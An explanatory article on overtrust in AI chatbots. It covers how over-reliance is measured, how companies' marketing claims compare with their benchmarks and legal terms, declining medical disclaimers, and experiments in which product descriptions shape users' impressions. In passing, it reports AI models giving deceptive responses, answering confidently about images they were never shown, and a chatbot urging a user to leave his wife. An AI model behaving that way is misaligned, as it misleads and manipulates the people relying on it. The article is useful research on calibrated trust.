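# Why people overtrust fluent AI chatbots, and how marketing shapes what they expect

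## What overtrust is and how it is measured

Overtrust in an AI chatbot means believing it is more reliable than it is. A chatbot is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers requests in ordinary language. All chatbots make mistakes, but someone who overtrusts one expects fewer than it makes, and so may accept some that a warier reader would catch. Researchers use the term over-reliance for accepting a system's output when it is wrong.

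Engineers and psychologists studied overtrust in autopilots and ship navigation long before chatbots existed. Unlike those machines, a chatbot produces well-written paragraphs. It is also a consumer product, and the company selling it can shape what people expect before they use it.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a language model, a statistical model trained on a very large body of text. The model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for each token that could come next, given the text so far. The software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Companies train the model further so that it answers questions instead of continuing a passage. Many current chatbots also search the web or work through a long draft first, but they still produce the final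 answer one token at a time.

When a chatbot continues a sentence that begins "The town library opened in", it has to supply a year, and 1911 fits the grammar as well as 1923. If the training text mentioned this library often, the model will probably assign most of the probability to the right year. If the training text hardly mentioned it, the probability spreads over many years, but the model still picks one and the sentence reads just as smoothly. A false statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, note that models can put fabricated content into the same fluent and often confident language as facts, which makes the errors hard to detect. Fluency, or how easily a text reads, is therefore a poor guide to whether the text is true.

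The model's probabilities carry some information about whether an answer is right, but users rarely see them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which the model assigns its chosen answer a probability of 0.46, while a person who reads only the accompanying explanation puts the chance that it is right at 0.95. "Calibration gap" is the paper's term for the difference between people's confidence in a chatbot's answers and the model's own confidence.

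### Earlier research

People attributed understanding to chatbots even when the programs were far simpler. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA in the 1960s. The program looked for a keyword in the user's sentence, cut the sentence up around it and put the pieces into a template, so that "It seems that you hate me" came back as "What makes you think I hate you" (Weizenbaum, 1966). In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) recalled that his secretary, who knew she was typing to a machine, asked him to leave the room after a few sentences. He thought that users supplied most of the plausibility themselves, by crediting their partner with knowledge and insight. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) argues that Weizenbaum built the program to study this kind of interpretation and misinterpretation, and never meant to invent a chatbot. By 1976, Weizenbaum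 was writing that such a program could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in Smithsonian magazine). The anecdote about his secretary describes her impression of ELIZA, but not whether she acted on anything it printed.

Automation researchers studied actions from the start. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for over-reliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor a machine badly or make biased decisions, and "disuse" for rejecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See (2004) give examples of both in *Trust in Automation*. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support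 Under Conditions of Risk* describes automation bias as deferring to a system even when contrary evidence is available.

### Trust is a belief and reliance is an act

Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude based on beliefs about a machine, from reliance, which is behaviour. For a chatbot that answers factual questions, the belief that matters is how likely a given answer is to be right.

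Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the opposite example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best option available. Trust and reliance are only loosely related in experiments too. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people's questionnaire answers about relying on an AI system with how often they followed its advice. The correlation was 0.425, so the answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A survey in which people report high trust in chatbots is therefore weak evidence about what they accept from them, and it can't show overtrust unless researchers also measure how accurate the chatbots are.

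Calibration is the match between how sure someone is and how often they turn out to be right. When people judge a chatbot's answers, the simplest measure is a subtraction:

**Gap in belief = average confidence in the answers − share of the answers that are right**

People overtrust a chatbot when their average confidence in its answers exceeds the answers' accuracy. This average can hide errors that cancel out, such as too much confidence in medical answers and too little in arithmetic. Researchers therefore often sort answers into bands by stated confidence, measure the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and average these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each band. The result is called the expected calibration error.

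A well-calibrated user may still be unable to tell which answers are wrong. Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time, and a user is 80% sure of every answer. The gap is zero, but the user doesn't know which fifth of the answers to reject. The user also needs what Steyvers and colleagues call discrimination, the ability to tell answers that are likely to be right from those that are likely to be wrong.

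### Two error rates and a worked example

Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. There are two ways to fail, and each has its own rate:

**Over-reliance rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ wrong answers given**

**Under-reliance rate = right answers rejected ÷ right answers given**

The over-reliance rate measures how often users accept flawed answers, but not why. A user may have checked the answer and missed the flaw, or may have adopted it with little or no scrutiny, which the researchers Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender.

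Some studies report a single figure that combines cases where the AI's advice was right with cases where it was wrong, which can mislead readers about whether people got better at spotting errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

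Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Its user believes it got 95 right, so the gap in belief is 15 points. The user accepts 15 of the 20 wrong answers, an over-reliance rate of 75%, and rejects 4 of the 80 right ones, an under-reliance rate of 5%.

The user has rejected nine of the assistant's answers and works those questions out alone. The assistant was right on four of them, and the user gets one of those four right. The assistant was wrong on the other five, and the user gets three of those right. The final score is 76 + 1 + 3 = 80. The user would have scored the same by accepting every answer, because the assistant also got four of the nine right.

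Suppose instead that the user rejects 10 of the 20 wrong answers and gets six of those right, with everything else unchanged. The over-reliance rate falls to 50%, and the score rises to 76 + 1 + 6 = 83. Rejecting five more wrong answers adds only three points, because the user can notice that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. The gain also depends on which five answers the user rejects. If the user had picked them at random from the answers they had accepted, about four would have been correct.

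Rejecting an assistant's answer helps only when the user's own answer is more likely to be right. Schemmer and colleagues argue that if an adviser's errors follow no pattern a person could detect, the person performs best by always following the adviser when it is more accurate than they are on average, and never following it when it is less accurate. They give the example of automation that is right 99% of the time and a human who is right half the time. Someone who always followed that machine would be acting sensibly, yet would have an over-reliance rate of 100%. This policy may not be best when errors do follow a pattern, because a person can then learn which answers to check. It also may not be best when some errors do far more harm than others, because a score that weights every question equally counts a wrong drug dose the same as a wrong film title.

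### What the user would have answered alone

Neither rate takes account of what the user would have answered without help. Some of the 15 wrong answers in the example may have displaced a right answer that the user already had in mind. Others may have replaced one mistake with another. Schemmer and colleagues consider the difference important, ethically as well as statistically, and their method captures it. Participants answer first, then see the advice, then give a final answer. Cases in which the first answer and the advice agree drop out, because nobody can tell from them whom the participant relied on. The remaining cases give two measures:

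**Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the user was wrong at first, got right advice and ended up right ÷ all cases where the user was wrong at first and got right advice**

**Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the user was right at first, got wrong advice and stayed right ÷ all cases where the user was right at first and got wrong advice**

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A user who scored 1 on both would accept every useful correction and resist every harmful one, which Schemmer and colleagues treat as a theoretical goal. The table lists the eight possible outcomes, following the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026).

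| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Label from advice and final answer alone | Effect on the two measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | None |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | None |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Lowers RAIR |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Raises RAIR |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Lowers RSR |
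| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Raises RSR |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | None |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | None |

The worked example doesn't include the user's first answers, which RAIR and RSR require. Suppose that on the 20 questions with wrong advice, the user first got eight right and kept three of those answers. RSR is then 3 ÷ 8, or 0.375, and the wrong advice led the user to abandon five correct answers. Another user with the same 75% over-reliance rate might have first got only those three right and kept them all. That user's RSR is 1, because the wrong advice changed none of their correct answers.

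Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures in an experiment with 200 participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The advice came from a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, and the researchers chose the 16 reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. Participants who saw only the classifier's verdict kept a right answer despite wrong advice 72% of the time, but switched from a wrong answer to follow right advice only 30% of the time. Under-reliance was the larger problem here, though a one-line verdict is very different from a page of confident prose. For a second group, the researchers highlighted the words that had influenced the verdict. RAIR was higher in this group, at 39% compared with 30%, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Ratings of trust barely differed between the groups (4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale), so they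 would not have revealed the change on their own.

Researchers have not settled on one measure. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported over-reliance, eight under-reliance, ten RAIR and nine RSR. Many also used cruder figures, such as the agreement fraction, which is the share of decisions that match the system's. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports that figure alongside the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the user switched to the system's answer. Neither figure depends on whether the system was right. Twenty of the 22 studies recruited lay people or crowd workers, often for tasks outside their expertise, so a percentage from one experiment is hard to apply to another, and harder still to apply to a lawyer or nurse at work.

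### Why chatbots are harder to score

Most of these measures come from experiments in which a program gives one verdict on one case. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that they fail for chatbots. A user may rephrase a request several times and take something from each reply, which leaves no clear first answer to compare with a final one. A long reply can have correct facts but faulty logic, and a reader may accept one part and reject another. Many requests, such as those for advice about a career or a relationship, have no correct answer to check the reply against.

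They propose three changes. First, researchers would measure reliance in more detail than a single yes or no, for instance by recording how many of the chatbot's words or suggestions end up in the user's work. Second, researchers would judge outcomes as well as outputs. Over-reliance would mean relying on the chatbot and failing to get the desired result, and under-reliance would mean failing without it when success required relying on it. Third, researchers would collect supporting measures, such as whether users open the sources, what they ask next and how confident they are at the end.

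Outcomes depend partly on luck, so judging reliance by them would count a user as over-reliant for sensibly following a good adviser that makes a rare error. Under-reliance also becomes harder to establish, because someone has to work out what would have happened if the user had followed the advice. When a question has a known answer, the older rates remain easier to interpret.

Ibrahim and colleagues also consider the objection that over-reliance on chatbots may be neither common nor harmful, since there is little evidence of it in everyday use. They reply that the evidence is scarce partly because valid measures are missing, and that waiting is risky because the possible harms include a slow loss of skill. This is a fair reason to measure more, but missing data is not evidence that the harm is widespread. They have a stronger answer to the related claim that better models will solve the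 problem. They argue that as a system improves, its remaining errors become harder to detect because its output looks more convincing.

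## What companies tell the public about their chatbots

Companies begin to shape what people expect of a chatbot before they use it, through launch events, blog posts, charts of test scores, model names, price plans and advertisements. Journalists pass much of this on. Researchers use the term "framing" for what a user hears about a system before using it. The same companies describe their chatbots far more cautiously in their terms of use, notices inside the product and technical documents.

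### From a "PhD-level expert" to "the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-5, then its most capable model, on 7 August 2025. At a briefing beforehand, chief executive Sam Altman said that GPT-3 had felt like talking to a high school student and GPT-4 like talking to a college student. The BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'* (2025) quotes him as saying that GPT-5 was the first model that "really feels like talking to an expert in any topic". Altman was describing an impression, and a conversation can feel expert even when the answers are wrong.

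OpenAI wrote in its launch post, *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), that the model "puts expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands". It also promised "the best answer, every time" at the launch, according to Fortune (2025).

OpenAI's own test results were more modest. The company compared GPT-5 with human experts on complex work from more than 40 occupations, including law, logistics and engineering. The model did as well as the experts or better in roughly half the cases. That was striking for software, but someone who took "expert-level" literally would have expected more. OpenAI also called GPT-5 its best model yet for health questions and reported a score of 46.2% on HealthBench Hard, a difficult test graded on criteria from doctors. In the same passage, it reminded readers that ChatGPT does not replace a medical professional.

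A year later the claims were larger. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet* (2026), OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that works largely on its own and does better than people at most work with economic value. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Few users could test whether Astra outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

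OpenAI called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). An aligned model is one that acts as its developers and users intend. The announcement on OpenAI's community forum, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, opens with the slogan "Anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you. Fast." On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer tasks that gives partial credit, Astra did not fully complete every task. It scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes per task, beating OpenAI's previous model in about half the time.

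Anthropic, which makes Claude, mostly compared its models with its own earlier ones. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote that the model was more capable than any it had previously made generally available. It also passed on a report from the payments company Stripe that Fable 5 took one day to finish a software migration that would have taken a team more than two months. *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's product page for a later version, claims that the model "questions and verifies its own work" and can handle ambiguous problems for days. A reader could easily conclude that the model has already checked its work. Anthropic recommends a cheaper model, Claude Opus 5.5, for most everyday work.

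### What benchmark charts leave out

Most of these claims rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that companies use to compare models. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another without showing how often either will be wrong on a user's own questions, which is what users most need to know.

Which model ranks as "most intelligent" depends on the test. In the comparison tables that OpenAI published with Astra, the model leads on most rows. But on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from an outside company, Astra scores 61.2, below Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7 and two other Claude models. OpenAI published those numbers, but someone who reads only the headline won't see them.

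The best model on a test may still fail most of it. In OpenAI's table, Astra had the highest score on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, with 41.4%. Anthropic later published a table in which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% on the same test and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9%. Fable 5.2 had the top score, 41.3%, on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how many real freelance projects an AI can complete to an acceptable standard. A company with the top score could truthfully advertise its model as the best of those compared, but a customer who handed over a similar project should still expect a good chance of failure.

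Claims of relative improvement cause a similar problem. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5's responses, with web search switched on, were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than those of the older GPT-4o. If 20% of the old model's responses contained an error, 11% of the new model's would. If the old rate was 4%, the new one would be 2.2%. The 45% figure fits both cases, though a sensible user would check far more in the first.

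The word "hallucination" can also mean different things. OpenAI reports in its Astra tables that the rate on an internal hallucination benchmark fell from 12.2% to 4.2%. In the text of the post, it describes a test of how often the model misstates its own capabilities and reports an improvement of the same size. A user couldn't learn from either figure how often Astra gets a date or a drug dose wrong.

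Companies usually test their models under favourable conditions too. OpenAI ran the GPT-5 evaluations at a high reasoning effort setting, which it described as the upper bound of what a user might experience. People who used up their allowance got a smaller model. According to the notes to the Astra tables, each score is the best at any effort level, and the version in ChatGPT may give slightly different output. Anthropic also generally reports scores at the highest effort available. These are reasonable ways to find out what a model can do, but they give an optimistic picture of everyday use.

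The charts companies show the public are sometimes wrong. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* (2025) lists misleading performance graphs among the problems of the GPT-5 launch. In one graph from OpenAI's livestream, the bar for 52.8% was taller than the bar for 69.1%. Altman called it a "mega chart screwup" and said the version in the blog post was correct.

### Names, price plans and a cheese advertisement

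Many people never read a launch post, but they do see the product names in the menu. OpenAI called one version of its model "GPT-5 thinking". The name refers to the long draft that the model works through before it answers, and OpenAI measured fewer factual errors when the model did this. People who don't know this may take "thinking" to mean that the program has considered whether its answer is true. Microsoft named its assistant Copilot and later added Cowork, a feature that carries out tasks such as writing documents and sending email. People would normally trust the work of a copilot or a coworker without redoing it.

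Prices can also suggest quality. OpenAI reserved GPT-5 pro for more expensive subscriptions and tested it on over 1,000 prompts from real work. Outside experts preferred its answers to those of the cheaper GPT-5 thinking 67.8% of the time, and it made 22% fewer major errors. But it still made major errors, so anyone who took "pro" as a reason to stop checking could accept more wrong answers than before.

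Television advertisements have little room for caveats. A Google advertisement made for the Super Bowl in February 2025 showed the owner of a Wisconsin cheese shop using the company's chatbot, Gemini, to write a product description. The text on screen included the false claim that Gouda accounts for 50 to 60% of the world's cheese consumption. After a travel blogger pointed this out, Google executive Jerry Dischler replied that the figure was not a hallucination, because several websites carried it. That would explain the error, but the description would still mislead customers. Google then removed the figure from the advertisement.

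The Verge, a technology news site, reported soon afterwards that the shop's website had carried the same description since 2020. If so, Gemini had not written it, and the advertisement did not show what Gemini could do. Google's small print described the text as a creative writing aid and "not intended to be factual".

### How the excitement about ChatGPT spread

*Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) traces how companies, well-known commentators and the press together built up expectations of chatbots. Bareis studied the websites of six popular chatbots, public statements by 17 prominent figures, including Elon Musk and Bill Gates, and 86 articles from The New York Times, all from between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and August 2024. He looked for recurring metaphors and stories, and found four.

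Companies presented language models as sources of knowledge. In 2023 OpenAI greeted ChatGPT users with "Ask me anything", and Meta used nearly the same words for its own chatbot, although neither company could guarantee correct answers. Chatbots' strange behaviour also caused alarm, as when Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged a New York Times columnist to leave his wife. The newspaper described the industry as a battle between giants, using that language more than the chief executives did. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the newspaper that the word "race" sometimes worried him. Prominent figures predicted that AI would either save humanity or destroy it. Bareis argues that the frightening predictions fed the excitement as much as the hopeful ones, since both present chatbots as immensely powerful.

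Bareis notes that Google, IBM and the French company Mistral designed more sober landing pages, without the exaggerated promises of some other companies.

The study is good evidence of what the public heard. It is weaker evidence of what the public believed, because Bareis did not survey users, and weaker still on the providers' motives. He calls the first pattern "strategic ignorance" and argues that providers failed to make the limitations of chatbots clear. But OpenAI warned in its 2022 announcement of ChatGPT that answers could sound plausible and be incorrect, and an early version of the start screen listed incorrect information among the limitations, next to examples of what to ask. Altman wrote on Twitter that December that it was a mistake to rely on ChatGPT for anything important. Bareis also goes too far in describing everything a language model writes as fictional because the model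 predicts sequences of words. Sentences produced that way can be true or false.

### Terms of use and notices

Companies write very differently when they want to limit their legal liability. OpenAI's terms, quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft dismisses a trending Bing-era disclaimer* (2026), require users to accept that they rely on ChatGPT's output at their own risk and to agree not to treat it "as a sole source of truth or factual information". ITPro's *'That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today'* (2026) found similar wording in the terms of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and a warning from Anthropic that Claude's outputs may not always be accurate. The notices inside the products are shorter. By 2025 OpenAI was warning people, in a line beneath ChatGPT's text box, that the chatbot can make mistakes and asking them to check important information.

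Software contracts have long included sweeping disclaimers, which lawyers write to cover the worst case, so these clauses should not be read as the company's honest opinion or as proof that the launch post is a lie. They also give users little help in deciding what to check, because the same warning applies to a request for the capital of France and to a question about mixing two medicines.

OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5 included useful technical details. When the company removed the images from a set of questions about images, its earlier model o3 gave confident answers about the missing pictures 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. The company also reported that GPT-5, when reasoning, gave deceptive responses in 2.1% of a large set of realistic conversations, down from 4.8% for o3. Users of o3 would have learned a lot from the first result, but OpenAI presented it as a selling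 point for GPT-5, on the day GPT-5 replaced o3 as the default in ChatGPT.

### Microsoft Copilot

In April 2026, people on social media joked about the gap between advertising and small print after noticing a sentence in the terms of use for Copilot. Microsoft (2025) opens these terms, which took effect on 24 October 2025, by welcoming the reader to "your personal AI companion". Much further down, under a heading about disclosures and warnings, Microsoft wrote that Copilot is "for entertainment purposes only" and that people should not rely on it for important advice.

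The clause did not cover Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Microsoft sells to businesses for use at work. The terms excluded Microsoft 365 Copilot apps and services unless one of them specifically adopted the terms. They did cover the free-standing Copilot apps and websites, as well as conversations with Copilot through other Microsoft apps. A person who used Copilot both at home and at work might understandably not know which rules applied when.

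A Microsoft spokesperson told PCMag that the phrase was "legacy language" from when Copilot was a search companion in Bing. The company said the wording no longer reflected how people use the product and promised to change it in the next update. ITPro found a similar phrase in the 2023 terms, which supports part of this explanation. But Microsoft rewrote and reorganised the terms in October 2025 and added the word "only" to the sentence, so the phrase's age doesn't explain why Microsoft kept it.

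Microsoft gave better advice elsewhere in the same terms, warning that some responses "seem convincing but are incomplete, inaccurate, or inappropriate" and asking users to check Copilot's responses before making decisions. This at least explains why checking matters, unlike the label about entertainment.

By August 2026, Microsoft was describing the consumer version of Copilot as a tool for serious work. Its transparency note on how Copilot works and where it fails says that Copilot "helps you move from idea to finished work" (Microsoft, 2026). The listed uses include research, shopping, studying and, through Cowork, sending email and managing files. Microsoft still warns that Copilot may make up false content that sounds reasonable and may misrepresent reliable web pages it finds. It encourages users to review all content before acting on it.

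Microsoft also says in the note that developers often define an AI system's performance by its accuracy, but that two people may disagree about how useful the same Copilot response is. It therefore defines performance broadly, to mean "that the application performs as users expect".

This definition makes sense for a poem or a holiday plan, which has no correct answer to compare with, but it causes trouble for factual questions. Suppose Copilot gives someone the wrong date for a tax deadline in a clear and confident paragraph. By this definition Copilot performed well, because the user expected a clear and confident answer and got one, though they may never discover the mistake. The definition also depends on expectations that Microsoft's own marketing helps to create. The company does not ignore accuracy in practice, and the note describes separate tests for "ungrounded" content, meaning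 statements that the sources don't support.

### Disappearing medical disclaimers

A chatbot's answers can include warnings, such as a reminder that it is not a doctor. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measured how often models from different years include one. The researchers collected 500 medical questions that people commonly search for, 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin conditions. Between February and April 2025, they gave each item to each suitable model three times, pairing the images with simple questions such as "What does my chest X-ray mean?"

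They counted a response only if the model said it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so a suggestion to see a doctor did not count. The table gives their averages for the written questions.

| Year of the models' release | Responses with a medical disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

Disclaimers were less common on some of the topics where a mistake would be most dangerous. Across all years, models included one in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment, but in only 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of those about drug safety and interactions. With images, however, models added disclaimers more often in the riskier cases.

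The size of the fall is less certain than the table suggests. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model from 2022, and the mix of companies changed from year to year, so part of the trend may reflect the choice of models. For images, Sharma and colleagues report that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. But they also report that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a 2025 model, included disclaimers for 68.8% of chest X-rays and about 26% of the other images. A simple average of their percentages for the four 2025 models is about 10%, so the 1.05% figure looks too low.

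The clearest evidence comes from successive versions of GPT-4o, which the same company released under the same name. When responding about mammograms, the May 2024 version included a disclaimer 11.7% of the time, the August version did so 1.7% of the time, and the November version never did.

All the tests used the interface for software developers, so ordinary users might have seen other warnings on the screen, such as the line under ChatGPT's text box. The study would also count a response that only says "I am an AI" but not one that urges someone to see a doctor quickly, though the second may be safer.

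Nobody outside the companies knows why the disclaimers went away. Sharma and colleagues found that models that read the images more accurately tended to include fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64), but they could not link the decline to any particular design change. Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who did not work on the study, suggested a commercial motive in O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors* (2025), saying that leaving out disclaimers makes people worry less about false medical advice and so increases usage. That is plausible, but developers may instead have wanted to remove repetitive boilerplate, or users may have preferred answers without it. Users of 2025 models were much less likely to find a warning next to the medical advice itself, where it would be hardest to miss. How much such warnings change what people do is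 a separate question.

### The companies' side

Companies' boldest claims are often backed by real results. When OpenAI launched Astra, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests how well programs learn unfamiliar games, reported that Astra had used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. OpenAI also published a proof, produced with Astra's help, that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The best previous bound was 240. Very few people with doctorates in mathematics could have produced that result, so calling it "PhD-level" would understate it.

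Capabilities have also risen so quickly that old warnings go out of date. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 17.9% on the Remote Labor Index, and its successor scored 41.3%. Someone who gave up on chatbots in 2023 after catching one inventing a reference may now be rejecting a lot of correct answers. Advertising the improvement gives that person useful information. This defence of advertising is strongest for specific claims, such as a score on a named test. It is much weaker for claims like "any topic" or "every time", because a model that can prove a new theorem may still fail at a routine office task.

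Executives have also warned about overtrust. In June 2025, on the first episode of OpenAI's podcast, Altman said that people place a very high degree of trust in ChatGPT. He found this interesting because AI hallucinates, and said it should be a technology that people don't trust that much. Less than two months later, he compared GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert. Experts make mistakes too, so the two remarks don't strictly contradict each other, but people usually consult an expert so they don't have to check everything themselves.

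Google CEO Sundar Pichai told the BBC in November 2025 that people should not blindly trust what AI tools tell them, and should learn to use the tools for what they are good at. He also mentioned Google Search as a source of more reliable information, which is sound advice that also benefits Google. But people can use chatbots for what they are good at only if they know which questions chatbots handle well, and a promise of expert answers on any topic doesn't help them find out.

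## How a product description changes users' view of the same model

Someone may think highly of a chatbot because it has served them well, or because they heard good things about it beforehand. Researchers can separate these causes by giving people the same system with different descriptions. In their experiments, the description fairly consistently changes what people expect, and sometimes what they think after using the product. Researchers have much less evidence on whether it changes how many wrong answers people accept.

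### An experiment with mislabelled models

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people in the United States one of six models to work with, three from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5) and three older and newer versions of Anthropic's Claude. Before starting, each person saw a landing page that listed a model's name, release year and scores from 1 to 4 for reasoning, speed and creativity, next to other models from the same company. The reasoning and creativity scores came from LMArena, a public leaderboard based on user votes. Participants had to pass a three-question check before continuing.

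Participants often read a description of a different model from the one they used. The researchers paired every model with every description from the same company, which made 18 combinations, and assigned nine people to each. Someone who used GPT-3.5 after reading the page for GPT-5 was in the "oversold" group, while someone who used GPT-5 after reading the page for GPT-3.5 was in the "undersold" group. People in the "matched" group read about the model they used.

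Everyone then used the chatbot for the same three tasks: recreating a target picture, writing a message applying for a sales job, and turning strings of letters into funny acronyms. For the letters CRTW, one good entry was "Cats Request Tuna Weekends" and one poor entry was "Cat Rabbit Turtle Watermelon". The best entry in each task won $10.

Before and after the session, participants rated how useful and easy to use the model was on one questionnaire and how intelligent it seemed on another. The table gives the average ratings from before the session.

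| Group (54 people each) | Models they were about to use | Usefulness and ease (1–5) | Intelligence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversold | Two-thirds weakest, one-third middle | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Matched | One-third each | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Undersold | One-third middle, two-thirds strongest | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The oversold and undersold groups differed clearly in their ratings of intelligence and less strongly in their ratings of usefulness. The oversold and matched groups didn't differ significantly on either, but a flattering page may still have an effect, because a third of the matched group also saw the strongest model's page before using that model. Two-thirds of the oversold group saw that page, while two-thirds of the undersold group saw the weakest model's page. If the page alone explains the 0.67-point gap in intelligence ratings between these two groups, the strongest model's page raised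 ratings by about one point compared with the weakest model's page.

### What changed after people used the models

The gap narrowed during the session but did not close. Undersold participants raised their ratings, oversold participants lowered theirs, and even the matched group became slightly less impressed. The further the description was from the truth, the more people revised their ratings, and this held when the researchers controlled for model strength.

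The remaining gap is more striking because the undersold group had better models. If people had judged by performance alone, that group should have ended with higher ratings. But the size of the gap is uncertain, because Morabito and colleagues show the changes in a chart without tabulating the final ratings, and they tested the gap for significance before use but not after.

The researchers found no evidence that the descriptions had less influence on people who used chatbots often or felt comfortable with them. But they asked only about chatbots in general, so they couldn't tell who already had an opinion of GPT-5 or Claude.

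The groups also worked differently, mainly on the acronyms. Oversold participants sent more messages, which were shorter and closer together. They tended to give orders, such as "Try again". Undersold participants more often built on what the chatbot had written, for instance by asking it to keep an animal theme but make the joke funnier.

Oversold participants also copied more from the chatbot in the acronym task. The researchers compared each submitted acronym with the chatbot's most similar message, scoring similarity by how many characters would have to change to make the two texts identical. A score of 1 means they already are. The average was 0.32 in the oversold group, 0.17 in the undersold group and 0.15 in the matched group. In the job application task, scores were around 0.9 in all groups, and most people submitted something very close to the chatbot's draft.

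The differences on the acronym task may partly reflect the models. Nobody in the oversold group used the strongest models and nobody in the undersold group used the weakest, so oversold participants may have typed "Try again" because the chatbot kept producing bad jokes. The copying is harder to explain this way. If weak models alone caused it, the matched group, a third of whom used the weakest models, should have scored between the other two, but it scored lowest. Comparing people who used the same model would be a better test. The acronym task also always came last, so the effect could have built up over the session instead of depending on the type of task.

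### Output quality and impressions

GPT-5 graded everyone's final work without knowing which group had produced it. Each step up in model strength raised the score by 0.44 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread). Each step in the product description, from undersold to matched to oversold, was associated with a rise of 0.14 standard deviations, which chance could easily explain.

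The study detected no effect, but it could have missed a modest one. The grading was noisy because people disagree about which acronyms are funny. GPT-5's scores correlated with the average human rating at only 0.30, about the same as one human rater's scores with another's. In the picture task, the same image generator drew every picture, which left little room for differences.

Morabito and colleagues then looked at what predicted how far each person's opinion of the model rose or fell. The quality of the finished work hardly predicted the change. Its standardised coefficients, which run on roughly the same scale as a correlation, were −0.01 for usefulness and 0.11 for intelligence, and neither was statistically significant. Whether the model had met the person's expectations was a much better predictor (0.47 for usefulness and 0.50 for intelligence). So was the change in how capable the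 person felt when working with it (0.47 and 0.36).

The result for expectations is less informative than it looks, because people who say a model exceeded their expectations will tend to rate it higher than they did beforehand, so the two measures overlap. The researchers reply that participants answered the questions at different times and on different scales, but this removes only some of the overlap. The result for feeling capable is better evidence, because people were judging themselves rather than the model. But it is still a correlation, and a good opinion of the chatbot may have made people feel capable, rather than the reverse.

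The paper's title therefore overstates its findings. Using the product did move both mislabelled groups towards a more accurate view of it, but after about a quarter of an hour or more of work, their views were still not fully accurate.

### Other tests with identical systems

In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) offered 365 people in Britain a choice of two chatbots, one with five stars for performance and one with three. Both were the same model, GPT-4o mini. Fewer than 5% of participants chose the three-star version when they saw only the stars, but 39% did when they also saw an energy label that favoured it.

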